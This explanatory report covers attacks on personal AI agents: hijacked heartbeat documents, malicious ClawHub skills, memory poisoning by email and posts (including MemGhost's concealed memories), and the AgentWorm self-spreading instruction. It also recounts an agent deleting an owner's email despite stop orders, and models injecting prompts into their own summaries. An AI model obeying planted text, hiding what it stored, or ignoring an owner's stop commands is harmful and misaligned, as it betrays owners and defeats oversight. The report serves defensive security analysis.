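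Skill-Inject tested coding agents on models that were all old by December 2026. Newer models probably refuse more of the obviously harmful orders, but they may improve less on the context-dependent ones, because the deciding fact, who owns the server, isn't in the file. The researchers also didn't tailor their instructions to particular models, as a determined attacker would. Their agents had a task from the user to compare the instructions with, whereas an agent on a heartbeat run has only the standing order to follow the document.

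### Ordinary software updates itself too

Software that fetches instructions from the internet and follows them is nothing new in principle, but the precedent is hardly reassuring. A web browser regularly downloads new code from its maker and runs it, and hardly anyone reads the release notes. This gives the maker remote control of the owner's computer, just as an agent's fetched instructions give their publisher remote control of the agent. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, attackers exploited this kind of control by hiding malicious code in a software company's genuine updates.

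Makers of ordinary software have also had decades to build protections around updates. They usually sign and number each release, so a researcher can compare two versions to see what changed. An agent that fetches Moltbook's heartbeat document gets whatever is on the server at that moment. If the agent then does something strange, its owner may have no copy of the text it was following.

An ordinary app also has narrower permissions. A phone app that can't read the owner's photos has to ask before an update can give it that ability. A new sentence in a heartbeat document can direct a personal agent to use any of the many tools it already has. Li and colleagues similarly compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. Each plugin had to declare its operations in advance, its code ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Skills have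 no equivalent requirements.

Anyone can read the document, which is an advantage over a program. But someone can catch a hostile version only by reading it while it is up, and a website can send agents a different page from the one it shows to people.

### Is the publisher trustworthy?

There is no sign that Moltbook's operators ever tried to misuse the agents that followed their document. But an owner who trusts a publisher's intentions also relies on its security, and Moltbook's was poor. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said AI had written all of the site's code.

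*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw its researchers found on 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook launched. The code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor contained a key to its database. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may see what, but Moltbook had not set any. Anyone could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts. With an agent's token, an outsider could post and send messages as that agent.

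Outsiders could also edit posts, even after Moltbook's first fix. Wiz demonstrated this by changing a live post. Moltbook blocked the editing at 00:44 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it, and later reset all the tokens.

Wiz edited posts but does not report any access to the heartbeat document, a separate file on the website. The flaw let outsiders change what agents read on Moltbook, but Wiz's findings don't show that outsiders could also change the agents' standing instructions. The difference might not have mattered much for an agent that followed commands in posts.

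Control of a document can also change hands legally. Agent owners who joined in January were trusting a small project that an AI had coded, and by the end of March the document belonged to Meta. Meta probably protects its servers better, so this may have made the agents safer. But the mechanism did not require owners to approve the new publisher, and it would not have done so if the buyer had been a criminal.

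### How many agents a hostile version reaches

Suppose 10,000 agents each fetch a document every four hours, with their checks spread evenly over time. If a hostile version replaces the real one for an hour, about a quarter of the agents, or 2,500, will fetch it.

For N agents that check every T hours, a hostile version that stays up for d hours, and a share c of agents that comply, the general formula is:

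**agents that obey = N × c × d/T**

If d is longer than T, every agent fetches the hostile version at least once, so d/T counts as 1. The table uses a compliance rate of 40%, close to the lowest rate in Skill-Inject for context-dependent instructions when no rule forbids them.

| Agents | Time between checks | Hostile version is up for | Agents that fetch it | Agents that obey, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
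| 10,000 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 10,000 | 4,000 or more |
| 185,000 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 46,250 | 18,500 |

The three-hour row corresponds roughly to the time Moltbook took to block post editing after Wiz contacted it. That was fast for a weekend, but a hostile heartbeat document would still have reached three quarters of the agents by then. If the agents had checked every 30 minutes, it would have reached all of them in the first half-hour, before most publishers would have noticed anything.

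A realistic value for N is hard to choose. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the time of the breach, but Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Someone with 88 agents usually has one main inbox and one set of bank accounts, so the number of owners is a better guide to the possible harm. At one agent per owner, a hostile hour would have reached about 4,250 people. The last row uses Garcia's figure of about 185,000 active agents, which is probably too high for any single day because it counts agents that were active at some point during the study.

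The compliance rate also depends on what the instruction asks for, since more agents will upload a "backup" than will delete their owner's files. An agent that fetches the document twice has two chances to obey. If the two attempts were independent, a 40% rate would rise to 64%, but Skill-Inject suggests that the real increase is smaller, because a model that refuses an instruction once tends to refuse it again. Five independent attempts at GPT-5.2-Codex's single-attempt rate would succeed at least once 94% of the time, but the measured figure was 61.1%.

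Real checks also cluster in the daytime, because many computers are off at night. A hostile version posted on a weekday morning would therefore reach more agents than the formula predicts, and one posted at night would reach fewer. Restoring the real document stops more agents from fetching the hostile one, but it doesn't undo what agents that already fetched it have done or saved to their own files.

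### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub in early 2026, and criminals quickly took advantage. Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. Most had professional-looking documentation with instructions to install an extra program first. The program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

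Twenty-eight of the skills were disguised as tools for keeping an agent's software up to date. Another 29 had names that were misspellings or variants of "ClawHub". Two trading skills contained working code with a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer during normal use, so an owner who tested them would have seen them work.

Later counts differ a lot:

| Who counted | When | Malicious skills found |
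|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February | About 17% of those it analysed |
| Antiy CERT, cited by Li and colleagues | 5 February | At least 1,184, from twelve accounts |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 (under 8%) |

These figures don't form a trend, because the companies used different samples and probably different definitions. Antiy's total was higher than the one Koi published eleven days later, perhaps because Antiy included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's two counts are the most comparable, and they show that the number of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of the marketplace fell because ClawHub grew faster.

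The counts are also a poor measure of how many owners installed a malicious skill. A single popular skill can do more damage than hundreds that nobody downloads. Li and colleagues report that one malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. It collected passwords and access keys from software developers' machines. Attackers are known to inflate download counts to make their skills look popular, so the number of real victims may be much smaller.

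The hosting platforms removed that skill within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies survived on other websites and on the machines of everyone who had installed it. A skill is a folder of files that the owner copies, and a marketplace cannot delete those copies.

### How a skill changes after review

A reviewer can only check what a skill contains at the time of review. Li and colleagues describe several ways a safe skill can become dangerous afterwards.

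- **The publisher edits the skill.** The owner's approval applies to the skill's name and not to a particular version of its text, so an edited skill keeps the approval. The security company Snyk found skills that started out harmless and seemed designed to turn malicious once enough people had installed them.
- **Someone takes over the publisher's account.** The attacker's version then arrives as a routine update to people who already trust the skill.
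- **The skill depends on other software.** A skill's script may download a package from a public library each time it runs. If the script accepts the newest version, an attacker who controls the package can add malicious code without touching the skill. Researchers at SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026.
- **The skill refers to a web page.** The agent reads the page when it uses the skill, and whoever controls the page can change it. This is fetch-and-follow again, except that the agent fetches the page when a task calls for it instead of on a timer.

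The security company AIR tested the last of these on real users in June 2026. It wrote a skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool and submitted it to a collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The maintainers reviewed and accepted it, so a new skill from an unknown publisher gained credibility from the collection's stars. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to designers and marketers.

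The skill's files contained nothing malicious. They directed the agent to a documentation page AIR controlled, and AIR added instructions to that page after the skill had passed review. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and every security scanner AIR tried had marked it safe. The added instructions only collected the user's email address.

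The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, and the published accounts don't break it down by agent software or model. It also doesn't show how many agents would have obeyed a harmful order, because giving an email address to a web-design service looks like a normal part of signing up. The scanners failed regardless of the exact number, because when they checked the skill's files, neither the files nor the page contained anything for them to detect.

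A scanner can still detect that a skill relies on an outside page, as ClawHub's did with Moltbook, but many legitimate skills also rely on outside pages. AIR surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, refer to outside instructions that somebody else could change. Those skills had 6.7 million installations in total. Most of the pages are probably ordinary documentation that will never become malicious, so a scanner that blocked every such skill would mostly block useful ones.

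## Memories and rules the agent writes for itself

An agent may write a stranger's instructions into its own files, even if its owner installs no skills and keeps it off sites like Moltbook. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's persistent state. The attacker doesn't need access to the files, only a way to show the agent something it will save.

### How a claim loses its source

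Suppose a criminal emails the owner under the plumber's name, giving a new account number for future bills but not requesting a payment.

1. The agent reads the email during a heartbeat run at night.
2. It adds a line to MEMORY.md with the plumber's new account number.
3. The line leaves out who sent the email and whether anybody checked the claim.
4. When the next session starts, the software loads the line into the context window along with everything the owner has told the agent.

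Two months later the owner asks the agent to pay the plumber $240 for that day's visit, and the money goes to the criminal. No hostile message arrived that day for a filter to catch. Deleting the original email wouldn't have helped, because the agent no longer relied on it.

At step 3 the claim lost its provenance, the record of where it came from. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering" in their study of heartbeats. When an owner asks an agent to look something up, the answer usually includes a link, so the owner can decide whether to trust the site. When the agent recalls the same claim from memory, it looks like something the agent already knew. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who may keep believing a claim after forgetting that it came from an unreliable source.

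OpenClaw loads its memory files without marking how far to trust each line, so the agent can give a sentence some authority just because it is there. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this by placing a harmless convention in OpenClaw's memory, to add a short review of risks and assumptions to finished documents. They then gave the agent 30 office tasks that didn't mention the convention. The agent followed it in 14, and in none when the convention wasn't in memory.

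The agent also followed the convention in none of the tasks when the user's request overrode it, and in 4 tasks when another line in memory discouraged unrequested additions. An owner can therefore overrule a stored line, but has to know about it or anticipate it. The agent had reason to follow the convention, because good assistants follow a house style and nothing in the file suggested that this one came from anyone but the owner.

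### Facts, preferences and rules

An agent may store facts, preferences or rules about its owner's affairs, and a false entry of any kind can do harm.

| Kind of entry | Honest example | What a false one can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The plumber's account number | Send the next payment to a criminal |
| Preference | The owner likes to settle small bills the same day | Make the agent less inclined to wait and ask |
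| Rule | Pay the plumber's bills under $300 without asking | Remove the check altogether |

A filter that looks for commands can detect a malicious rule but not a false fact, because a fact contains no command. The agent still uses stored facts to fill in the details of its tasks. If the owner says "send my tax papers to the accountant", the address in memory determines who receives them. An attacker who changes that address gets the same result as one who successfully orders the agent to send the papers to a stranger.

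*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) tested attacks of this kind, including an email claiming that a colleague's address had changed. The tests ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems from the research literature, each with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

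Detection depended heavily on wording. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A filter trained for the purpose caught none of either.

The design of the memory also affected how often attacks worked. One system, ExpeL, stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples to learn from instead of established facts. False memories changed its behaviour less often than they changed the other systems', in 28% to 63% of tests depending on the model. But ordinary injected commands worked on it 92% of the time, far more often than on any other system, and almost never worked on most of the others.

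An agent can also store a hostile rule and never follow it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded separately whether the agent kept a rule that the source had no right to set, and whether it followed the rule later. In one example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. After the researchers remove the note and start a new session, the agent names Harbor Clearing when asked for a routine summary.

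One study tested OpenClaw 2026.7.1 and Claude Code 2.1.228, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once a rule from outside content was in memory, it redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In 56% of cases on average, the agent followed the rule, finished the task and did nothing odd, so an owner checking whether the work was complete would have had no reason to worry. However, the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so the study is better evidence about what stored rules do than about how easily strangers can get them stored.

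### False posts read during a heartbeat

The heartbeat study of March 2026 shows that memory poisoning doesn't require a command. Zhang and colleagues built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, so they could plant false posts without exposing anyone's real agent to them. Five OpenClaw agents read the posts during heartbeat runs. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. They differed only in the persona in SOUL.md, which was bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical.

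In three of the nine scenarios, a post recommended a version of a real software package that had a known security hole. In three others, a post promoted one of two invented cryptocurrency services and hid its flaw. In the last three, a discussion cited an academic paper that didn't exist. The owner then gave the agent a related task, such as advising on which version to install. A run counted as misled if the agent recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated the invented paper as real.

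None of the posts contained an injected command. They were the sort of confident, wrong advice that people post online every day.

When the owner asked in the same session, the bold agent gave misled answers in 61% of runs and the skeptical one in 17%. The average for the five was 47%, and web search lowered it only to 44%. These rates are for posts by a moderator where all the comments agreed. The comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and the effect fell sharply when even one commenter expressed doubt. This helps attackers, because someone who can't become a moderator can still open several accounts and use them to agree with his own post.

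A false claim could reach a later session only if the agent saved it. The researchers varied how strongly the owner asked the agent to save things, but none of these requests mentioned the false post.

| What the owner asked for | False claim saved | Misled in a later session | Misled, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
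| Save what it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Make sure everything important was saved | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Review the whole session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

An owner who made the last request might reasonably have thought "the session" meant their own conversation, because the chat window didn't show what the agent had read in the background.

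The 76% figure comes from a test in which the researchers directed the agent to the false post. In a more realistic version, the agent browsed a feed where only one post in twenty was false. Even with the strongest request, agents saved the false claim in 28.9% of runs and later gave misled answers in 17.8%, or 11.1% with web search. These lower rates are probably a better guide to an agent that browses widely. An inbox may be different, because an agent that handles mail has to pay attention to each message.

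All these results come from small samples. Five personas and nine scenarios make 45 combinations, and the later-session percentages are consistent with one run of each, in which case 75.6% would be 34 runs and 17.8% would be 8. The study also used only one cheap model.

The 0% in the first row is reassuring, but it applies to posts that made no effort to get into memory.

### MemGhost and the email that has to stay unnoticed

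The same team published a test of deliberate memory poisoning by email in July 2026. MemGhost, described by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, is a program that writes an email to plant a chosen false memory. It gets a single attempt at each agent and no feedback. The attack succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent saves the false memory.
- The agent's reply to its owner gives no sign of this.
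- The memory changes what the agent does in a new session, when the email is no longer in the context window.

The second condition makes this test harder than most. If the agent mentions that it has saved a new account number for the plumber, the owner can object before the agent sends any money.

The researchers built WhisperBench to measure all three. It has 108 cases covering health and safety, money, accuracy of information, computer security and disruption to work. Each case has an inbox with one hostile email among ordinary ones, a false fact or preference for the attacker to plant, and a natural question for the owner to ask in a later session. The researchers used 52 cases to develop the attack and held back the other 56 to test it.

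| Agent and model | During a background run | When the owner asked about email |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% (49 of 56) | 75.0% |
| Agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% (40 of 56) | 48.2% |
| Agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |

The best-known results, 87.5% and 71.4%, are both for background runs, in which the agent often sends its owner no message. The two results also come from different software, so the gap between them isn't purely a difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

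MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory 98.2% of the time, but it did well in the last column because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, where the owner could see what it was doing. Models that leave out their reasoning and report briefly are more pleasant to use, but they also make this attack harder to notice.

Five simpler, hand-written attacks failed every time on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tried having the owner ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, the attack success rate then fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. This is an easy precaution, but GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the owner would have had to read the report and then delete the entry.

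The way the researchers chose their cases probably raised the success rates. They started with 200 candidate false memories, put each one directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. If the attack had failed on all the discarded candidates, a success rate of 87.5% on the rest would be about 47% of all 200. However, a real attacker could also test false memories in advance and discard those that didn't work. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

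### Poisoned files on a live OpenClaw

An experiment from April 2026 measured what an agent with poisoned files would do with working accounts. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected OpenClaw to Gmail, to files on a Mac Mini and to Stripe, a payment service, in its test mode. They divided the agent's persistent state into three parts:

- **Capability:** the skills that determine what the agent can do, including any scripts.
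- **Identity:** the files that describe the agent's persona, its owner and its rules of behaviour.
- **Knowledge:** what the agent has learned, mainly in MEMORY.md.

The 12 scenarios included emailing a scan of the owner's passport to a stranger, forwarding medical notes, cancelling customers' subscriptions and permanently deleting email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation. The researchers ran every case five times on each model, and the table gives average success rates.

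| Model | No poisoning | Capability poisoned | Identity poisoned | Knowledge poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |

In one attack on the agent's stored knowledge, the attacker got it to falsely record that its owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When the agent later received a vague request to do the usual refunds, it took this record of past behavior as permission and refunded customers without checking. Before the poisoning, it had treated batch refunds as a serious step and asked for confirmation.

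Identity poisoning more often changed whom the agent trusted. In one case the attacker added a web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. When asked to back up some settings, the agent uploaded login credentials to that address. It still identified the credentials as sensitive but treated the destination as approved.

These rates are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to strangers' emails. The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, the kind of chat app owners use to talk to OpenClaw, so the agent had some reason to think that its owner was asking for the changes. A good assistant would note down a backup address if its owner asked. In half of the knowledge cases, the attacker planted the false claim in the current conversation instead of a file, so those cases didn't test long-term memory.

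### Multiplying the two steps

The attack on identity files worked only if the agent saved the change and later acted on it. Wang and colleagues measured how often each step happened, so multiplying the two rates should give roughly the overall success rate.

| Model | Saved the change | Acted on it once saved | Product | Measured overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
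| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 33.1% |

The product for Sonnet 4.5 is 2.4 percentage points below the measured total, which ordinary variation between runs easily explains. For Opus 4.6 it is 6.7 points above, about three times the standard error (the typical difference due to chance), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The products for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also above the measured totals, by 10.2 and 2.7 points.

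One likely reason is that the second rate came from separate runs, in which the researchers put the poisoned text into the files themselves. In the full attack, the agent wrote the entry, and it may have used milder words than the attacker would have or left out a detail the attack needed.

Averages can also mislead when the two steps are related. Suppose an agent always saves one kind of change but never acts on it, and never saves another kind but would always act on it. If the two kinds are equally common, each step has a rate of 50% and the product is 25%, but the attack never works. A milder version of this may have happened with Opus 4.6 if it tended to save the changes it was less likely to act on. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

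### Is the weakness structural?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their live test that the weakness is structural rather than specific to particular models. An agent has to be able to edit its own files to learn. The software loads those files into every session, and a model that relies on them will sometimes act on false entries. On this view, a better model reduces the damage, but false entries can still reach it through the files.

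The paper's evidence for this is that poisoning raised the success rate on all four models and at least tripled it on Opus 4.6, the most resistant of them. But this shows only that the four models share a weakness, which might come from the same gap in their training.

Ma and colleagues ran a better test in October, keeping the same models and changing the software. Their attacks arrived in emails, chat posts, a developer forum and a marketplace listing, and succeeded in 372 of 480 trials on ordinary OpenClaw. The researchers then separated the memory by trust, so that the agent could store an outsider's claim but not act on it until it passed a check against trusted entries. With the same four models, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials. In the trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claims still got into the untrusted part of memory 119 times out of 120, so the improvement came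 from how the software handled claims after storing them.

This is strong evidence that the design of the software matters, although the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and there were only four scenarios. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) provides further evidence of this, since results could differ between agent programs even when both used the same model. Attack success rates in later sessions ranged from 30.8% to 92.5%.

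*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* extends the argument from memory to the agent's own program files and settings. In the February 2026 code, OpenClaw could access both, and its main session ran without isolation by default. An injected command could in theory get it to switch off its own security features, though the IBM researchers inferred this from the code and didn't demonstrate it. They regard the risk as a consequence of letting the agent act with its owner's powers, and think no single bug fix would remove it.

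The large differences between models count against the stronger versions of the claim. In the live test, poisoned knowledge worked twice as often on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.6. The differences were much larger when the attacker put a harmful instruction in the text of a skill. That attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, 40.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.0% on GPT-5.4 and 3.3% on Opus 4.6. Because the weakness almost disappears when the model is changed, it is at least partly a fault of the model. Even the persona made a difference in the heartbeat study, where the skeptical and bold agents had the same model and software.

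But when the attacker hid the harmful step in a skill's script, the attack succeeded every time on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. They ran the script without reading it, so Opus's better judgement didn't help. GPT-5.4 sometimes read scripts first and refused to run them, which lowered the attack's success rate to 77.1%.

"Structural" therefore seems right in the sense that the software gives every model the same dangerous route from a stranger's text to a later action. Better models still seem able to help a good deal, since they can decline to save a doubtful claim, record who made it, or ask before acting on it. But if MEMORY.md contains only the plumber's account number, no model can tell from that line where the number came from.

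It is unclear whether later versions of OpenClaw prevent this. The heartbeat study used a January release, and the developers have since changed how the software records background runs. But *MemHarmBench* included OpenClaw 2026.7.1, which is about six months newer, and found that stored rules redirected at least 59% of later decisions with every combination of software and model. That study used older models, and its first task helped get the rule stored in memory.

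The evidence on newer models is thinner. Ma and colleagues tested the most recent models in these experiments, which were GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Plus and Sonnet 4.6. Without the new memory design, the attacks succeeded in 81% of trials on Sonnet 4.6 and 76% on the other three combined. None of the experiments used the leading models of December 2026, which may well do better. In the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 rarely fell for false product claims, often because it checked with the merchant. To do the same with an unsourced line in its memory, an agent would first have to suspect that the line needed checking.

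## How one error spreads

Error propagation happens when later decisions rely on an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent misreads the departure time of its owner's flight, then relies on the wrong time when it books a taxi, moves a meeting and messages the owner's sister. Correcting the departure time in the agent's notes doesn't fix those three further errors.

An error can spread by three routes, and each has its own remedy:

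- **Along one agent's steps:** a later step uses a wrong result from an earlier one. A check between the two steps stops it.
- **From one agent to another:** an agent passes on a false claim or a bad instruction, and the recipient acts on it or saves it. It stops if the recipient treats the message as a stranger's, or can't change its own instructions because of it.
- **From one shared source to many agents:** a fault in a document, skill or model reaches every agent that relies on it. Correcting the source protects agents that haven't used it yet.

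### The instruction Yue's agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her email because of an error in its own steps, with no attacker involved. She had asked it to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so (Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, OpenClaw's automatic summary of the older part of a session. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. The agent then trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

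Her explanation is plausible, because a model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its context window. TechBriefly (2026) reported it as fact, but Yue was less sure. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but may have missed one. She says she hadn't worked that part out. The screenshot Willison describes contains the agent's commands and Yue's replies, but not the summary, so it can't confirm that the rule was missing.

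The lost rule also doesn't explain why the agent kept running commands after Yue objected. At 6:01 pm Yue told it not to do that, then told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. Those were new orders, so the earlier compaction can't have removed them. The software may have held them until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and failed to follow them.

Tom's Hardware notes that a rule saved in MEMORY.md effectively survives compaction, and the agent edited that file itself after the incident. This precaution is sensible, but the model can still fail to follow a rule that is in its context. It would be safer for the software to withhold the delete tool until the owner approves, because that doesn't depend on what the compaction summary includes.

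A summary can also introduce new instructions. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a report by OpenAI that some of its models in training had written prompt injections against themselves into their compaction summaries.

### The document Instinct invented

Instinct's founder explained another failure without an attacker in September 2026. The agent had invented a document and then built on the invention.

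An error can spread because the model's output stays in its context window, where nothing marks an invented document as a guess. The later steps may all be reasonable on the assumption that the document exists. Asking the agent to reread the conversation won't necessarily help, because the conversation is internally consistent.

The remedy is to check the agent's claims against something outside the conversation. Software can require the agent to open any document it cites, and stop the task if there is nothing to open. This is easy for a file but much harder for a remark that somebody supposedly made on the telephone.

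### AgentWorm

An accidental error can also spread beyond the agent that made it. At Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent to work through a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The incident ended with sensitive user data exposed to people who had no right to see it. Landymore, in *Panic Stations*, attributes this to a hallucination and "a game of telephone".

A computer worm doesn't need such an accident, because it copies itself from one machine to the next. In a worm for AI agents, what gets copied is text. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, first posted in March, built one for OpenClaw 2026.3.12 and tested it on an isolated network. In general terms, it works as follows:

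1. An infected agent persuades another agent to save some text in the file that holds its standing instructions.
2. OpenClaw loads that file at the start of the next session, and the agent carries out a harmful task the text describes.
3. The text also instructs the agent to pass it on to the agents it meets.

A trial counted as a success only if all three things happened. The researchers tested three ways of delivering the text, three harmful tasks and five models, and ran 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all.

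| How the text arrived | All five models | MiniMax-M2.5 (most compliant) | Kimi-K2.5 (most resistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a web page | 51% | 66% | 37% |
| Through a skill | 82% | 91% | 53% |
| In a direct message | 55% | 96% | 31% |
| Overall | 63% | 84% | 40% |

With up to three attempts at each agent, the worm succeeded 78% of the time overall against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 56% of the time against both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super. Its average success rate on the first attempt was about 46% across the five models.

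The testbed made it easier for the worm to spread and succeed. The agents talked in a quiet channel, while a real channel has other traffic and may include a person who notices a strange request. The researchers expect slower spread and lower success rates in practice. They did not test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The 63% figure understates how often the text spread, though, because a trial didn't count as a successful attack if the agent passed the text on but the harmful task didn't run. Counting every agent that passed it on gives about 73%. When the researchers blocked the commands that the harmful tasks needed, none of the tasks ran, but the agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% for the same four models without the block. The owner of such an agent would see no damage while it infected others. Running the tools in an isolated sandbox, so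 that changes to the instruction file didn't last, stopped the worm completely.

### A single chain and an outbreak

Suppose an infected agent has a 63% chance of infecting each new agent it contacts. If each agent contacts only the next one in a line, the chance that the infection is passed on five times in a row is 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

The worm can keep spreading because an infected agent can contact more than one other agent. If each infected agent contacts two clean ones, it infects 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 of them on average. Each generation is then 26% larger than the last, and the fifth has about 3.2 newly infected agents for every one at the start. With one contact each, the average is 0.63 and the outbreak shrinks.

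*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that spread tends to grow once agents interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per contact. If p is 63%, the threshold is about 1.6 contacts. An outbreak can still die out above that threshold, because the first few contacts may all escape infection. With two contacts per agent, an outbreak that starts from one agent has about a 34% chance of dying out.

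These calculations assume that the result of one contact doesn't affect the chance of success at any other, that every contact is with a clean agent, and that nobody removes the worm. The 63% figure is an average over very different models. If every agent ran Kimi-K2.5, two contacts would produce 0.8 new infections and the outbreak would shrink. With MiniMax-M2.5, they would produce 1.68.

The researchers also measured chains directly, running 30 of up to five hops for each way of delivering the text. They appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5, their default model, so the rates are higher than 63%.

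| How the text arrived | Success per hop | Average hops | Chains reaching five hops, if independent | Chains reaching five hops, as implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a skill | 96% | 4.8 | 82% | 80% |
| Through a web page | 86% | 4.1 | 47% | 33% |
| In a direct message | 74% | 3.0 | 22% | About 0% |

The last column is calculated from the two published averages, assuming that each chain ended at its first failure. For direct messages, 30 chains averaging 3.0 hops give 90 successful hops. At a 74% success rate per hop, 90 successes take about 122 attempts. Roughly 32 of those attempts fail, which is enough to end all 30 chains early.

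The assumption of independence therefore works well for skills but badly for direct messages, where the early hops must have succeeded more often than 74% and the later ones less often. This fits the researchers' explanation that copies degrade. Every agent receives the same file when the text is in a skill or a web page, but each agent writes a direct message out again, so small changes build up. A coordinator's order became a suggestion from a peer, and the directions about what to change became vaguer.

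Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents with five contacts each per cycle. If owners cleaned up 5% of infections each cycle, 95% to 97% of the agents would end up infected. If they cleaned up half, 37% to 58% would still end up infected. The paper calls five contacts conservative, but that number is an assumption. A personal agent that mostly handles its owner's mail may not be able to change the instructions of even two other agents.

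### Copies that change and keep spreading

*Mind Viruses* (August 2026) suggests that a message can keep spreading between agents even as its content degrades. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed beliefs and goals along chains of agents modelled on OpenClaw, which kept their files between sessions but not their conversations. Over ten hops, many of the messages changed. One about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. The rate of infection didn't necessarily fall as the message degraded, because the part that survived was often the request to pass it on.

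The team also tested four messages that told agents to do something specific, such as delete files. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), all four survived 20 hops, and some infected new agents more successfully at the end than at the start. The researchers had refined the messages over many rounds, so unrefined text would probably do worse.

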